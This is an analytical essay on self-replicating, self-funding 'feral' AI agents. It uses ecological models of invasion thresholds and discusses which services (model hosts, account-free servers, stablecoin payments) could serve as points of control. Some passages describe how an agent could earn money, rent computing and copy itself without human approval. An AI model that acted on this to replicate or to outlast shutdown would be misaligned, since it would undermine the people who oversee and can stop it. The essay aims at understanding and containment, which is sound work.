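Hu and Fangting use the word feral for an agent whose owner has died, lost its keys or stopped paying attention. Their paper is speculative design, built around an imaginary technical standard from 2035 that would require every such agent to have a human owner and an heir. It doesn't estimate how many feral agents exist. They also discuss a real system, Spore.fun, launched in 2024, where agents hold their own money, issue cryptocurrency tokens to pay their costs and create successor agents. Some of its agents died out under market pressure, so even an environment built for agents doesn't guarantee that they last.

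Some writers on AI policy compare self-funding agents to a new species entering an ecosystem. They expect some of these agents to be useful and others to make money through crime, depending on how people respond, and they worry that banning the agents completely would lead more of them to crime. The comparison usefully draws attention to an agent's surroundings as well as the agent itself. But most introduced species never become invasive, so the comparison gives no reason to assume that these agents will become established.

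*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging the risk from AI with indicators from theoretical ecology, and derives three from models of populations and ecosystems. These indicators would be most useful if they warned of growth before it became obvious, since an invading plant is usually easiest to control while it is still scarce.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, offer a simple model of such growth. Suppose that each agent in a population tries to add new agents and succeeds with probability q. Each success adds κ agents on average, and a fraction μ of existing agents is lost during the time an attempt takes. The population grows only if

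κq > μ, or q > μ/κ

With κ = 2 and μ = 0.2, the population grows only if the success rate exceeds 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, it shrinks whatever its size.

The result changes if agents work together and larger groups succeed more often. Suppose a lone agent still has a 5 per cent chance of success, and each doubling of the group cuts the chance of failure by one hundredth of its value. The chance of success then reaches 10 per cent in a group of about 42. Groups smaller than this shrink and larger ones grow, although no single agent is more capable. Crawley and Tanaka conclude that tests on a few agents can't guarantee the safety of a large population, and recommend increasing the numbers gradually under controlled conditions.

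This is an Allee threshold, but a small group of agents in this model fails because its members have too few others like themselves to work with, whereas a small stand of pines fails because it sustains too little of its partner fungus. The model therefore supports the idea of a minimum population but doesn't show that services act as partners.

The model's losses include agents that run out of money or lose access to services they need. If hosts and model companies shut down agents twice as fast, so that μ is 0.4, the success rate has to exceed 20 per cent. With the same invented numbers, the threshold rises from about 42 agents to about 140,000. The exact figures mean little, and Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy. But the model shows that when teamwork adds only a little to each agent's chances, a moderate increase in shutdowns could greatly raise the number of agents needed for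 growth.

### Whether the services already suffice

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that the technical parts of a self-supporting agent already exist. Cryptocurrency wallets let a program hold money without a bank account. Some companies accept cryptocurrency as payment for using models, and some cloud services accept it for computing power. An agent could therefore earn money, rent a machine and put a copy of itself on it without anybody's approval. If the paper is right, agents are like an introduced plant whose partner is already present.

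According to one account, a replicating agent's expected income has to cover its costs, which include model use, hosting, transaction fees and failed attempts. New copies also have to appear faster than people take old ones down.

The evidence on income is mixed. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about 200 dollars in a week. At that rate it would make roughly 870 dollars a month, enough to rent an A100 at the cheaper rates, but one week doesn't show that the income would last. They also cite a 2025 test in which the best agents completed only 2.5 per cent of realistic freelance projects, but models have improved considerably since then. The OpenLife agents later earned almost nothing, though they weren't set up mainly to make money.

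Qu and colleagues accept that earning enough is the main obstacle for now. They worry less about control by cloud companies and governments, which they say would affect how common these agents are but not whether they exist. Their argument holds for a single agent, which might survive somewhere for a long time, but a population eventually disappears if shutdowns keep the average below one successor per agent.

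A better test would resemble the greenhouse experiment on Isla Victoria, where seedlings grew in the same soil with and without added fungi. Researchers could give identical agents the same starting money on a closed network with imitation services. Half would have services designed for agents, and half would have only ordinary services that require a human customer. Within each half, some agents would receive an allowance and others would have to earn enough to cover their running costs. Nobody would create accounts for any of the agents.

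If agents with an allowance kept going only where they had the special services, the barrier would be access to those services, but if agents without an allowance failed with or without the services, the barrier would be income. The researchers would also need to count working copies, since an agent that pays its own bills but never makes one hasn't started a population. OpenLife covered only one part of this design, because its agents received both an allowance and human help with accounts.

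### Which services could be points of control

Controlling a partner works best when the partner isn't yet established, few suppliers provide it and the invader has no substitute for it. By these standards, the companies that host the most capable models are best placed to stop agents made only of text, because there are few of these companies and every request passes through their computers. Their advantage will shrink as open-weight models improve, and they can't control a copy that runs its own model.

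The case for acting early is clearest for servers sold to agents without requiring an account. The suppliers are few and new, so a government could still require each one to know which person is responsible for an agent. This rule would not affect agents on hijacked machines and would inconvenience lawful experimenters somewhat, but it would keep such hosts closer to Cloudflare's arrangement, in which a person has to accept the terms.

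Payments look like an even narrower channel. *AI Agents Are Starting to Pay for Things in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that a single stablecoin, USDC, settles 98.8 per cent of payments by AI agents. A stablecoin's issuer can freeze money, and Hu and Fangting list this as one way to contain an agent that nobody can switch off. But agents could use USDC for most payments without depending on it, just as star-thistle can still set some seed without honeybees. Freezing particular accounts would probably slow harmful agents more often than it stopped them, and freezing many at once would hurt the lawful users who make most of the payments.

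Free websites for sharing models are a poor place to intervene once a model is popular, because removing the model stops new downloads but thousands of people may already have copies. The websites have more influence before they publish a model.

There are too many ordinary hosts for them to keep every agent out, but each can shut down the agents it finds. *Personality Self-Replicators* recommends that hosts plan now how to recognise servers running such agents, because a small population will be easier to remove than one that has spread and changed. It gives the example of Emotet, a malicious program that was spreading again within a year of authorities in eight countries seizing its servers in 2021.
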